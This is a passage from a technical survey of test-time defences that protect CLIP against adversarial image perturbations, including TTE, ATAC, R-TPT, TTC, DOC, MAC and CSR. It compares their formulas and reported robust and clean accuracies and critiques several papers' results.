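The AOM results that Fu and Zhang list for nine datasets, with ViT-B/32 and PGD at 1/255, average 34.7% robust and 56.7% clean accuracy, against 2.4% and 59.6% for plain CLIP. On the same datasets, TTE averaged 32.0% robust accuracy in Xing and colleagues' tests. The strength of the noise probably explains much of why it works here after failing above. Xing and colleagues found that an attacked image's embedding is unusually stable under weak noise but moves disproportionately far once the noise is strong enough. Averaging several noisy copies also removes much of the random error that a single copy would add.

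Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, use geometric changes instead of noise. Their method, augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction, makes five views: a horizontal flip and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. It then computes

$$d_i = f(x) - f(x_i), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i, \qquad c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \cos(d_i, \bar d).$$

Each $d_i$ is the drift between the original embedding and one view's embedding, and $c$ measures whether the drifts point the same way. They scatter on a clean image but tend to align on an attacked one, because each view partly undoes the same attack. If $c$ exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with $f(x) + 7\bar d$ and rescales it to unit length. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged.

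The sign in this formula is puzzling. If $v$ is the average embedding of the views, then $f(x) + 7\bar d$ equals $8f(x) - 7v$, which is further from the views than the attacked embedding is. Su and Balogh's explanation, that the views point back to the correct meaning, requires the opposite sign. With that sign, the correction would give $7v - 6f(x)$, a point well beyond the average view. Their pseudocode has the same sign as their formulas, so the sign may be more than a misprint in one equation.

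Across 13 datasets, ATAC's reported accuracy against PGD at 4/255 was 80.9%, well above its clean accuracy of 60.2%. Country211 involves naming the country where a photograph was taken, and plain CLIP gets 15.3% of its clean images right. ATAC gets 65.6% of the attacked images right, so the attack seems to have made the photographs easier to classify.

Su and Balogh offer a convincing explanation. An untargeted attack needs the correct label and pushes the embedding directly away from that class, so a defence that estimates the direction of the push and reverses it can recover the label. They tested this idea on six datasets by varying how much the attack depends on the label.

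| Attack on ATAC | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD at 4/255 that stops at the first misclassification | 54.1% |
| Label-free attack | 37.5% |
| Targeted attack | 35.4% |

An attacker with a larger budget can still use any smaller perturbation, or none, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget or exceed clean accuracy. ATAC scored 60.0% at 1/255 over the 13 datasets, so its true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 60.0%, and the reported 80.9% is at least 20.9 points too high. Su and Balogh describe the attacks in the table as extreme settings. That is fair for a budget of 127.5/255, but targeted attacks and early stopping are ordinary choices.

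Tests of different views also support the explanation of why pooling works. On five datasets, fixed flips and rotations gave 76.6% robust accuracy against PGD at 4/255, while colour changes, which don't move any part of the attacker's pattern, gave 2.7%.

### Test-time prompt tuning

CLIP's classifier consists of text embeddings, so a defence can also adapt the text. Shu and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022 to help CLIP with unfamiliar kinds of images, not to resist attacks. TPT replaces the words "a photo of a" with context vectors $\omega$, text encoder inputs that don't have to correspond to real words. All classes share these vectors, which are followed by the name of each class.

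TPT adjusts the vectors by means of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For class probabilities $p$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

which is 0 if one class has all the probability and largest if every class has the same share. For each test image, TPT works as follows:

1. Create a batch of random views, typically 64, and compute the class probabilities for each.
2. Keep the views with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that a confident prediction is more likely to be right.
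3. Average the probabilities of these views.
4. Change $\omega$ by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average.
5. Classify the image with the adjusted prompt, then restore the original prompt for the next image.

The gradient passes through the text encoder, but neither encoder's weights change. Lowering the entropy of the averaged prediction requires the views to be confident and to agree. This helps on clean images, where the model classifies most views correctly. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that TPT raised clean accuracy on eight datasets from 53.2% to 55.2%.

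Step 2 harms the defence under attack, because the attacked image is often the most confident view. In the TTE example, the cat probabilities were 2% for the attacked image and 70%, 60% and 80% for the crops. If TPT keeps the two most confident views, it keeps the attacked image and the 80% crop. Their average is 41% cat and 59% dog, so the quickest way to lower its entropy is to move the prompt towards dog.

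Tuning the prompt does little to counter an attack because TPT doesn't change the attacked image's embedding and moves the text embeddings only slightly. In Sheng and colleagues' tests with PGD at 1/255, TPT's average robust accuracy was 3.6%, against 2.4% for plain CLIP. Changing the wording by hand doesn't protect the model either. When they computed attacks with one prompt template and ran CLIP with another, CLIP remained vulnerable for all six templates they tried.

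### What R-TPT changes

R-TPT, for robust test-time prompt tuning, changes both the objective and the final vote. Sheng and colleagues start by splitting TPT's entropy into two parts. If $B$ is the set of selected views and $\bar p$ their average prediction, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \Big( H(p^b) + \mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar p) \Big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar p)$, measures how far one view's prediction is from the average. Minimising it pulls the views' predictions together. On a clean image they already agree, so this term has little effect. On an attacked image it pulls the good views' predictions towards an average that the attack has distorted. R-TPT drops this term and minimises only the mean of the views' separate entropies, $H(p^b)$.

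This can reverse the direction of the update. If a small change of prompt shifts the score difference between cat and dog by the same amount for the attacked image and the 80% crop, the attacked image's entropy hardly changes, because its prediction is already close to certain. The crop's entropy changes about three times as much. Minimising the two entropies separately therefore moves the prompt towards cat, whereas minimising the entropy of their average prediction moved it towards dog.

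R-TPT's final prediction is a weighted average over all views. The reliability $r_i$ of view $i$ is its mean cosine similarity to its $n$ nearest neighbours among the other views, and a softmax turns the reliabilities into weights. Sheng and colleagues expect good views to form a cluster and the attacked image to lie outside it, and they report a weight close to zero for the attacked image. The printed formula cannot produce this. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without a scaling factor no view's weight could be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times another's. The implementation presumably multiplies the reliabilities by a large constant before the softmax.

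The team then added the components one at a time. The accuracies below are averages over the eight datasets for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The attack is PGD at 1/255 on plain CLIP, so it doesn't account for the defence.

| Average the views? | Weight them by reliability? | Tune the prompt? | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 55.2% | 3.6% |
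| Yes | No | No | 50.6% | 41.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 53.3% | 44.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 53.7% | 45.8% |

Plain averaging accounts for almost all of the robustness. Tuning adds 3.0 points to the plain average and 1.5 points to the weighted one. It mainly helps clean accuracy, by making up for the losses that averaging causes. The table doesn't show how much the new objective helps, because the row with tuning alone repeats TPT's results exactly and no row combines TPT's old objective with the vote.

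These averages include FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft models on which every method's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. Plain CLIP, for example, scores 15.7% on both. Other teams measured 0% for attacked CLIP on this dataset, so the attack was probably never applied to these images. Leaving the dataset out raises R-TPT's average from 45.8% to 49.9% and that of plain view averaging from 41.3% to 44.8%, so the ranking doesn't change.

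Pooling also accounts for most of the gain on a fine-tuned encoder. When Sheng and colleagues applied R-TPT to a TeCoA-trained CLIP model, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 13.1% to 21.7%. Plain averaging alone reached 19.8%. Large numbers of views seem unnecessary. On a human-action dataset, cutting the batch from 64 views to 16 lowered R-TPT's robust accuracy only from 41.0% to 40.0%.

An independent comparison by Nie and colleagues also favours R-TPT over simpler pooling. On ViT-B/16 against 10-step PGD at 1/255, R-TPT reached 51.2% robust accuracy, compared with 34.5% for the low-pass filter and 23.7% for TTE. R-TPT kept 63.3% clean accuracy, almost the same as plain CLIP, but it takes far longer per image and loses much of its robustness under stronger attacks.

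Two later methods try to choose better views. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to find informative parts of the image that the attack has not corrupted. It reports 40.3% robust accuracy on ViT-B/32, 5.0 points above R-TPT. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores the quality of each view and uses the scores to tune the prompt and weight the vote. It reports strong robustness with few views.

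### Prompts for images, and optimal transport

R-TPT's prompt changes only the text embeddings. TAPT (test-time adversarial prompt tuning) learns prompts for both the image and text encoders. According to Fu and Zhang, it tunes these prompts on each test image to lower the entropy across views and to narrow the gap between the features of attacked and clean images. TAPT can therefore change the image embedding directly, whereas R-TPT can change it only through its choice of views. The comparison with clean images also gives TAPT a reference outside the attacked image, which is useful because entropy can be low even when the predicted class is wrong.

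COLA maps the attacked image's embedding into the subspace spanned by the class text embeddings, then matches images to classes by optimal transport, without tuning a prompt. The mapping is meant to discard distortions unrelated to any class. But an orthogonal projection onto the whole subspace could not change the prediction. It removes only the part perpendicular to every text embedding, so the image's dot product with each class stays the same. Any gain must come from using a smaller subspace or from the transport step. In Fu and Zhang's comparison on nine datasets, COLA averages 46.2% robust and 62.0% clean accuracy, against 34.7% and 56.7% for AOM.

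Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. RITA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, treats an image as a distribution over $N$ views and each class as a distribution over $M = 4$ learned prompts. Its distance from the image to class $k$ is

$$d_k = \min_{T} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} T_{nm} \Big(1 - \cos\big(f(x_n), g(t_k^m)\big)\Big) - \lambda h(T).$$

The plan $T$ specifies how much weight passes from each view to each prompt. The weights leaving each view must sum to $1/N$, and those reaching each prompt must sum to $1/M$. The entropy term $\lambda h(T)$ spreads the weight out and lets a fast algorithm find the plan. RITA predicts the class with the smallest distance.

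In an example with $\lambda = 0$, an image has two views and the class "cat" has two prompts. Matching view 1 has a cost of 0.72 with prompt 1 and 0.76 with prompt 2, while the costs for view 2 are 0.79 and 0.75. The lowest-cost plan matches view 1 with prompt 1 and view 2 with prompt 2, for an average cost of 0.735. Averaging all four costs would give 0.755. Transport therefore favours a class whose prompts fit different views, perhaps one for the whole animal and another for a close crop of its head.

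Zhu and colleagues say that transport reduces the influence of views that the attack has corrupted, but the constraints limit this reduction. A corrupted view must still send out its full weight of $1/N$, so the plan can only change which prompts receive that weight. With one prompt per class, that is fixed too, and the distance is the average dissimilarity over the views. R-TPT's reliability weights, by contrast, can almost remove a view from the vote.

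RITA also keeps a cache of embeddings from earlier test images. It stores confident views under the class that CLIP assigns to them, rotates each class's stored embeddings towards its text embeddings, and adds the transport distance between the new image and this collection. The cache provides evidence that a single attacked image cannot. But a confident mistake enters the cache under the wrong class, so one attacked image may affect how later ones are classified. R-TPT avoids this risk because it treats every image separately.

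### Randomised smoothing

None of these methods proves that an attack must fail. Randomised smoothing does, for perturbations up to a certain size. It classifies many copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If the winning class has probability $p_A > 1/2$ under the noise, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

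$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the answer. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof works because an attacker can only shift the centre of the noise. Two Gaussian distributions with nearby centres overlap heavily, so a small shift cannot change the vote much. After a shift of length $s$, the winning class still has a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 97.7\%$, this lower bound is 84.1% at $s = 0.5$ and reaches 50% at $s = 1.0$, which is the certified radius. The bound holds however the attacker searches for the shift, with or without gradients.

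The attacks in the CLIP literature use the l-infinity norm, and the conversion is severe. If every one of the $d$ pixel values changes by $\varepsilon$, the l2 norm of the perturbation is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A radius $R$ therefore covers every l-infinity attack only up to $R/\sqrt{d}$. CLIP's usual input has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, so a radius of 1.0 guarantees

$$\frac{1.0}{388} \approx 0.00258 \approx \frac{0.66}{255}.$$

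That falls short of even the smallest common test budget. Covering 1/255 takes a radius of 1.52, and covering 4/255 takes 6.09.

More noise enlarges the radius only while the classifier still recognises the image. The defender must also estimate $p_A$ from a finite sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying 1/255 at CLIP's input size then requires a $\sigma$ of at least 0.40, or 102 of the 255 pixel levels. Certifying 4/255 requires at least 1.6, which is more than the full range from black to white. Su and Balogh note that added noise shifts CLIP's embeddings more than changes of colour do, so plain CLIP is poorly suited to smoothing at these noise levels without further training or a denoiser in front of it.

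## Counterattacks that push an image away from its embedding

Random noise hardly changes an attacked image's embedding, because its effects mostly cancel. A defender who has CLIP's weights can instead use gradients to compute a second perturbation, as the attacker did for the first. The hard part is choosing the objective. The attacker usually knows the correct class and lowers its score, but the defender doesn't know which class's score to raise.

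### Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense

Two methods for conventional image classifiers deal with the missing label in different ways. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) puts the classifier's own prediction $\hat y$ in its place. Starting from $\gamma^{(0)} = 0$, the method takes $K$ steps of the form

$$\gamma^{(k+1)} = \gamma^{(k)} - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x + \gamma^{(k)}, \hat y)\big)$$

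and classifies $x + \gamma^{(K)}$. This is PGD with the sign reversed. Each step lowers the loss for the predicted class, so the classifier becomes more certain of what it already predicted.

The defence moves every trial image back towards its current class before the classifier scores it, which can hinder an attacker who searches by querying the defended system. The paper derives conditions under which SimBA, an attack that tries small changes and observes the scores, finds no adversarial image. It is less clear why the method should help once an attack has succeeded, because if CLIP already takes an attacked image of a cat for a dog, the steps move it further towards "dog".

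Xing and colleagues adapted Anti-adversary to CLIP by raising the image's similarity to its closest class sentence, in two steps with a budget of 4/255. Averaged over their 16 datasets, robust accuracy against PGD at 1/255 rose from 2.7% to 12.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.4%. Only reinforcing CLIP's predictions would have left both figures unchanged, so the steps must sometimes overshoot or raise another class's similarity more than the predicted one's. The small gain in robustness looks like a side effect of this.

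Wu and colleagues proposed Hedge Defense, also in 2021. As Xing and colleagues describe it, the method avoids guessing the label by raising the loss for all $K$ classes together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p(y_k \mid x + \delta).$$

Wu and colleagues had found that the loss surface is smoother around the correct class. Pushing up every loss should therefore hurt the wrong classes more than the right one. They worked with adversarially trained classifiers, and there is a reason to doubt that the idea carries over to plain CLIP. In terms of the logits $\ell_i$, the gradient of this objective is

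$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (K p_i - 1)\, \nabla \ell_i,$$

so a step tends to raise the score of any class whose probability exceeds $1/K$ and to lower the others. Suppose an attack has left the three-class example at 98% dog and 2% cat. The weights are then +1.94 for dog, −0.94 for cat and −1 for truck, which again favours dog. Only an encoder that responds very unevenly to the different classes could turn this into a recovery. On CLIP, with 20 steps at 4/255, Hedge Defense reached 13.8% robust accuracy and 56.6% clean accuracy. When the attack's budget was 4/255, neither method kept more than 1.2%.

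### Test-time counterattack, step by step

Test-time counterattack (TTC), the method of Xing and colleagues, uses no class at all. For an incoming image $x$, which may be clean or attacked, it looks for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from where it is now:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_c} \big\| f(x + \delta) - f(x) \big\|_2 .$$

The objective comes from a label-free attack by Schlarmann and colleagues, so the defender in effect attacks the incoming image a second time. If the first attack has put the embedding in the wrong place, moving it away may bring it back to a better one. If the image is clean, moving it away can only do harm, so TTC first tests whether to intervene. The full procedure, with the published settings, is as follows:

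1. Draw uniform random noise $\delta^{(0)}$ of up to 4/255 and compute the drift ratio $\rho = \|f(x + \delta^{(0)}) - f(x)\| / \|f(x)\|$.
2. If $\rho$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify $x + \delta^{(0)}$.
3. Otherwise, take $N$ steps of PGD from $\delta^{(0)}$, each of which increases the distance from $f(x)$, and project back to 4/255 after each step.
4. Combine all the perturbations along the way into $\sum_j w_j\, \delta^{(j)}$, where $w_j$ is proportional to $e^{2j}$.
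5. Add the combined perturbation to the image and classify the result.

For example, if an embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.15 and TTC counterattacks. If the noise moves it by 2.4, the ratio is 0.24 and TTC stops. With two steps, the weights in step 4 are 1.6% for the initial noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second, so the last perturbation dominates. The random start also gives the counterattack a gradient to follow. Like any label-free attack, it would have none if it began from the incoming image.

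Because of step 2, TTC alters every image, even those it treats as clean. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 81.2%, exactly the same as with random noise alone, while plain CLIP reaches 85.1%. Apparently the gate stopped the counterattack on all these images, and the noise caused the whole loss. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs, the same noise happens to raise clean accuracy from 42.6% to 53.2%, which improves TTC's average. With two counterattack steps, clean accuracy falls by an average of 1.8 points over the 16 datasets, but by 2.6 points if EuroSAT is excluded.

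### False stability

The gate treats a small drift as a sign of attack, though one might expect attacked images to be more fragile. Xing and colleagues measured the ratio on 100 images from each dataset, both clean and after an attack at 1/255. Attacked images were unusually stable under noise of 1/255 and 4/255 but drifted disproportionately under stronger noise, while the drift of clean images rose steadily. The team calls this "false stability" and describes the attacked image as trapped in a "toxic surrounding".

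They support the finding with a first-order argument. For small noise $n$,

$$f(x + n) - f(x) \approx J(x)\, n,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every embedding coordinate with respect to every pixel value. PGD has moved the attacked image $x'$ along the direction to which the encoder responds most strongly for the purpose of raising the loss. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions and has only a tiny component along that one. The embedding of $x'$ should therefore barely react to it.

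This argument is incomplete, because random noise has an equally tiny component along the attack direction at the clean image. For uniform noise of up to $\varepsilon$, the expected squared drift is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J n\|^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} \sum_{j,i} \left(\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

which depends on the size of all the derivatives together. False stability requires them to be smaller overall at $x'$ than at $x$, relative to the length of the embedding, and nothing in the argument shows that they are. One possible reason is that repeated steps uphill tend to end on a plateau, where small changes have little effect. Strong noise would carry the image off the plateau, which fits the disproportionate drift. The effect rests on measurements in any case, and may depend on the model and the attack.

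In their work on Hedge Defense, Wu and colleagues reported the opposite, that small noise affects adversarial images more than clean ones. Their classifiers were adversarially trained, which could explain the difference. Xing and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP orders of magnitude less sensitive to pixel noise, so when they apply TTC to a fine-tuned model, they compute the drift ratio with the original encoder.

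### Robustness gained and clean accuracy lost

Xing and colleagues tested TTC on their 16 datasets against ten-step PGD computed on plain CLIP. At 1/255, two counterattack steps gave 39.2% robust accuracy, 5.9 points more than TTE, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points over three runs. At 4/255, five steps gave 20.6%, more than twice TTE's result. PCAM slightly inflates these averages. It has only two classes, so plain CLIP's 52.0% on clean images and TTC's 52.9% under attack are both close to guessing. Without PCAM, the two averages fall to 38.3% and 18.8%.

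The extra steps are expensive on clean images:

| Dataset | Plain CLIP | TTC, two steps | TTC, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 49.4% | 34.0% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.5% | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.4% | 83.4% | 64.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.0% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Average of all 16 | 61.5% | 59.8% | 56.0% |

The gate stops the counterattack on clean images from datasets such as CIFAR-10 but often fails to do so on ImageNet, so the average understates the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet. Noise alone leaves ImageNet clean accuracy at 59.3%, and five counterattack steps lower it by a further 25.3 points, so TTC must have counterattacked at least a quarter of the clean images. Robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 rises from zero to 12.7%. That gain would outweigh the loss only for an operator who expected attacks on most incoming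 images.

Raising the threshold increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. With two steps and attacks at 1/255, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 restores clean accuracy to 61.5% but cuts robust accuracy to 18.1%, while raising it to 0.4 gives 47.8% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy. The best setting also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy from 28.8% to 52.4%, so at 0.2 the gate was adding only noise to many attacked images.

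The number of steps is harder to choose, since the defender doesn't know the attack's budget. Against attacks at 1/255, TTC needs fewer than three steps on most datasets, and robust accuracy declines with too many. Against attacks at 4/255, TTC needs more steps. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three when the attack is unknown.

TTC also makes adversarially fine-tuned encoders more robust, but the gain is small for most of them. At 1/255 it adds 2.5 points to TeCoA, 2.1 to PMG-AFT and 13.9 to FARE, which reaches 33.9%. Xing and colleagues attribute FARE's larger gain to its greater remaining sensitivity, because a counterattack needs an encoder that responds to small changes. All three combinations are less robust than plain CLIP with TTC, which reaches 39.2%, and have lower clean accuracy. The attacks in these tests targeted the model without TTC, but Xing and colleagues also outline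 an attack that takes the counterattack into account.

### Distance without a destination

The accuracy losses on clean images follow from the objective, which rewards distance from the current embedding regardless of direction. In the first-order approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the embedding by $J\delta$, and $-\delta$ moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. If $\delta$ moves an attacked cat image, now misclassified as "dog", back towards "cat", then $-\delta$ moves it further towards "dog", and the objective scores both perturbations equally.

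The random start and the encoder's curvature can each break the tie between pushing the image further in the attack's direction and moving it back. The random start is as likely to favour the wrong direction as the right one. Curvature may favour moving back, because PGD has already pushed the image a long way and pushing it further may change the embedding less and less, whereas the embedding responds strongly on the way back. If so, moving back increases the distance from the attacked image's embedding more than pushing further does. That would explain why TTC works as well as it does, but it depends on the shape of the encoder around each image. With 1,000 classes, an image that moves away from "dog" also need not end at "cat".

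The objective also has no natural stopping point. The distance from the original embedding keeps increasing after the image reaches the correct class, and further steps can push the image out of that class again. Most clean images start in the correct class, so every step is unnecessary for them and risks causing a misclassification.

### DOC and the search for varied directions

Later counterattacks keep TTC's objective but apply it differently. DOC, from *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), varies the direction of the steps. FPT-Noise, from the paper of the same name (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), varies the strength of the noise. MAC, from *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026), counterattacks more than one view of the image. In the table below, all attacks are computed on plain CLIP, and the last column gives TTC's robust accuracy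 on the same datasets.

| Method | Attack | Datasets | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOC | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 16 | 58.3% | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| FPT-Noise | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 16 | 60.4% | 55.1% | 39.2% |
| MAC | PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 | 10 | 58.7% | 45.2% | 6.8% |
| MAC | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 5 | 66.6% | 36.8% | 23.9% |

Jiang and colleagues argue that TTC's search is too narrow. The attacker maximised a classification loss and the defender maximises a distance, so following the gradient of the distance exactly can overfit to the wrong goal. DOC (directional orthogonal counterattack) adds randomness to each step. It scales the gradient to a unit vector $g$, draws a random vector, removes the part of it that lies along $g$ and scales the rest to a unit vector $r^\perp$. The update is then

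$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \mu)\,(g + \lambda r^\perp), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = P\big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(m_t)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the random part, $m_t$ is a running average of the directions so far and $P$ projects back into the budget of 4/255. DOC takes four steps of 3/255.

Making the random vector orthogonal to the gradient $g$ changes it very little, because a random unit vector across 150,528 pixel values typically has a component of only about 1/388 along $g$. DOC therefore effectively adds noise to the gradient before taking its sign. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, $\lambda = 1$ reverses about a quarter of the signs in a single update without momentum. Each step then changes a good share of the pixel values at random while still increasing the distance overall.

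DOC also replaces TTC's single noisy copy with several, measures their average drift in angle, and uses a smooth weight instead of a yes-or-no gate. The paper is inconsistent about how to interpret this drift score. According to its text, a large drift indicates an attack, the reverse of false stability, but its formula gives the counterattack more weight when the drift is small, as TTC does. The formula is probably right, because turning on the score improves clean accuracy.

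In the ablation, the random directions and momentum together raised robust accuracy from 21.4% to 31.8% without helping clean accuracy. The score alone raised clean accuracy from 55.7% to 58.2% and robust accuracy by only 1.9 points. DOC still loses clean accuracy on ImageNet, where it reaches 41.9%, which is better than the 32.4% the same team measured for TTC but 17.8 points below plain CLIP.

### FPT-Noise and the strength of the noise

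Deng and colleagues object that TTC uses the same noise strength for every image and needs a different number of steps for each attack budget. Their method, FPT-Noise, always takes two steps, starting from Gaussian noise whose strength is computed from the image's CLIP features by a small network with a self-attention layer. They say this network needs no pre-training, so it is unclear how it computes a strength that suits the image.

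Its gate measures the embedding's drift under noise of 4/255 and of 32/255, then divides the difference by the length of the original embedding. This uses false stability, since an attacked image's embedding should barely move under the weak noise but move a lot under the strong noise. For example, if the two drifts are 0.1 and 0.6 times the original embedding's length, the difference of 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.32, and the image receives the full counterattack.

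If the difference $\rho$ is below the threshold, FPT-Noise also checks how the counterattack changes the embedding's length. Deng and colleagues observed that attacks shorten the embedding and counterattacks lengthen it again, while a clean embedding keeps roughly the same length. If the counterattack lengthens the embedding by more than 12.5%, the method still applies it in full. Otherwise, it multiplies the perturbation by $e^{10(\rho - 0.32)}$, which is 0.37 for a difference of 0.22. Finally, it applies TTE, the averaging over flips and crops.

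This last step makes the headline robust accuracy of 55.1% difficult to interpret, because it comes from a counterattack and TTE together, and every variant in the ablation includes TTE. Replacing the image-specific noise with random noise lowered accuracy to 20.4%, and using TTC's gate instead of the new one lowered it to 46.7%. The 20.4% is below the 33.3% that Xing and colleagues measured for TTE alone, so either the random noise interferes with the averaging or the two teams' versions of TTE differ.

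The comparison with older defences is also unreliable in places. Deng and colleagues report 24.1% for Anti-adversary, twice what Xing and colleagues found with the same stated budget and number of steps. In Deng and colleagues' AutoAttack results, Hedge Defense has the same scores as undefended CLIP on every dataset. FPT-Noise scores 56.9% under AutoAttack, higher than under ten-step PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger test of a fixed model.

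TTC's measured accuracy under AutoAttack also varies between papers. Deng and colleagues found 6.9% at 1/255, Kim and Um found 8.4% at 4/255 on ten datasets, and the baseline in Jiang and colleagues' ablation kept 22.0% at 4/255 on 16 datasets. In other tests, APGD alone reduced TTC's accuracy to nearly zero.

### MAC and the choice of images

Kim and Um criticise TTC for guiding its counterattack with only the version of the image that the attacker perturbed directly, and for using a noise test that poorly measures how badly the attack has damaged the image. MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack) addresses the first problem by using two views, the original and a copy that is slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled, sometimes with added blur, noise or a colour change. It moves each view away from its own embedding, in four steps with a budget of 8/255, and averages the resulting class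 similarities.

For the second fault, MAC measures how far a further random transformation moves each view's embedding, relative to its length. If this "corruption degree" is $d$, the counterattack on that view receives the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - 0.7)/0.01}}.$$

A degree of 0.68 gives a weight of 0.12, and 0.72 gives 0.88, so the "soft" weight is close to a hard gate at 0.7. This gate works in the opposite direction from TTC's, because here a large movement of the embedding indicates an attack. Unlike noise, a rotation or shift displaces the attacker's pattern, so the embedding of an attacked image changes sharply.

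Most of MAC's advantage comes from this weight. Going from one view to two raised robust accuracy by nearly 5 points, whereas replacing the corruption degree with TTC's noise drift lowered it by 37.7 points, to about 7.5%. The counterattack can evidently correct many images that TTC's gate excludes. The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* shows that, across 20 datasets, the corruption degree rises steadily with the attack's budget, while the noise drift may rise, fall or level off. On ImageNet sketches, for example, the drift rises between budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 and falls at 8/255. A drift threshold chosen on clean images cannot reliably identify attacked images if their drift varies this irregularly.

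TTC's robust accuracy fell as its budget grew, from 6.8% at 4/255 to 3.9% at 8/255 and 1.3% at 16/255. The budget also sets the strength of the noise in TTC's gate, so a larger budget probably pushed more attacked images over the fixed threshold of 0.2, where the counterattack stops. MAC still reached 33.7% at 4/255.

MAC's improvement on clean images is just as important. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy is 61.7%, compared with 62.2% for plain CLIP in the same tests, and its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD is 47.6%. A defence can therefore move an image away from its embedding without ruining clean accuracy, provided that the gate seldom selects clean images.

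The 38-point gap between MAC and TTC in the 100-step test overstates the difference between them. Kim and Um ran TTC with its default settings, and its clean accuracy of 51.8% on ImageNet suggests that they used two counterattack steps instead of the five its designers used at this budget. In their second comparison, on five other datasets, they took TTC's results from its original paper, and the gap was 13 points.

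MAC also depends heavily on geometric changes (rotations, shifts and scaling). Removing them cut robust accuracy from 45.2% to 6.0%, while removing blur, noise or colour changes lowered it by at most 2.9 points. The threshold of 0.7 suits the large movements that geometric changes cause, so without them the weight probably stays near zero and most attacked images go uncorrected. An attacker can exploit this dependence without knowing that MAC is in use. Kim and Um also tested DI²-FGSM, an attack on plain CLIP that randomly resizes the image during the search so that the perturbation relies less on exact pixel alignment. It reduced MAC's robust accuracy to 21.3% with the same budget and number of steps as their main PGD test.

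## Corrections that give the image a direction to move in

TTC and its successors move an image away from its current embedding but give it no destination. Two defences from 2026 use altered copies of the incoming image to find one, since the defender has neither the clean image nor its label. Nie and colleagues' Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR) blurs a copy of the image and moves the original towards the blurred copy's embedding. Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD) makes 31 different copies and moves the image in the direction in which their embeddings shift together.

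### What blurring does to an attacked image

CSR is based on how image embeddings change under low-pass filtering. Nie and colleagues passed clean, noisy and attacked versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs through filters of increasing strength and computed the cosine similarity between each image's embeddings before and after filtering. For clean images, the similarity fell slowly as the filter removed more detail, and images with Gaussian noise of up to 4/255 behaved almost identically. For attacked images, it dropped sharply, even when the attack's budget was only 1/255.

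The filter also removes random noise from noisy images, but the noise had hardly moved the embedding, so removing it changes little. The attack had moved the embedding a long way, so when the filter weakens the perturbation, the embedding moves part of the way back and becomes less similar to the attacked embedding.

CSR's filter removes more of the perturbation at high frequencies than at low ones. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each repeating a fixed number of times (cycles) across the picture. The filter has a radius of 40, so it leaves waves with few cycles nearly intact and increasingly weakens those above about 40 cycles. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave with 40 cycles repeats every 5.6 pixels.

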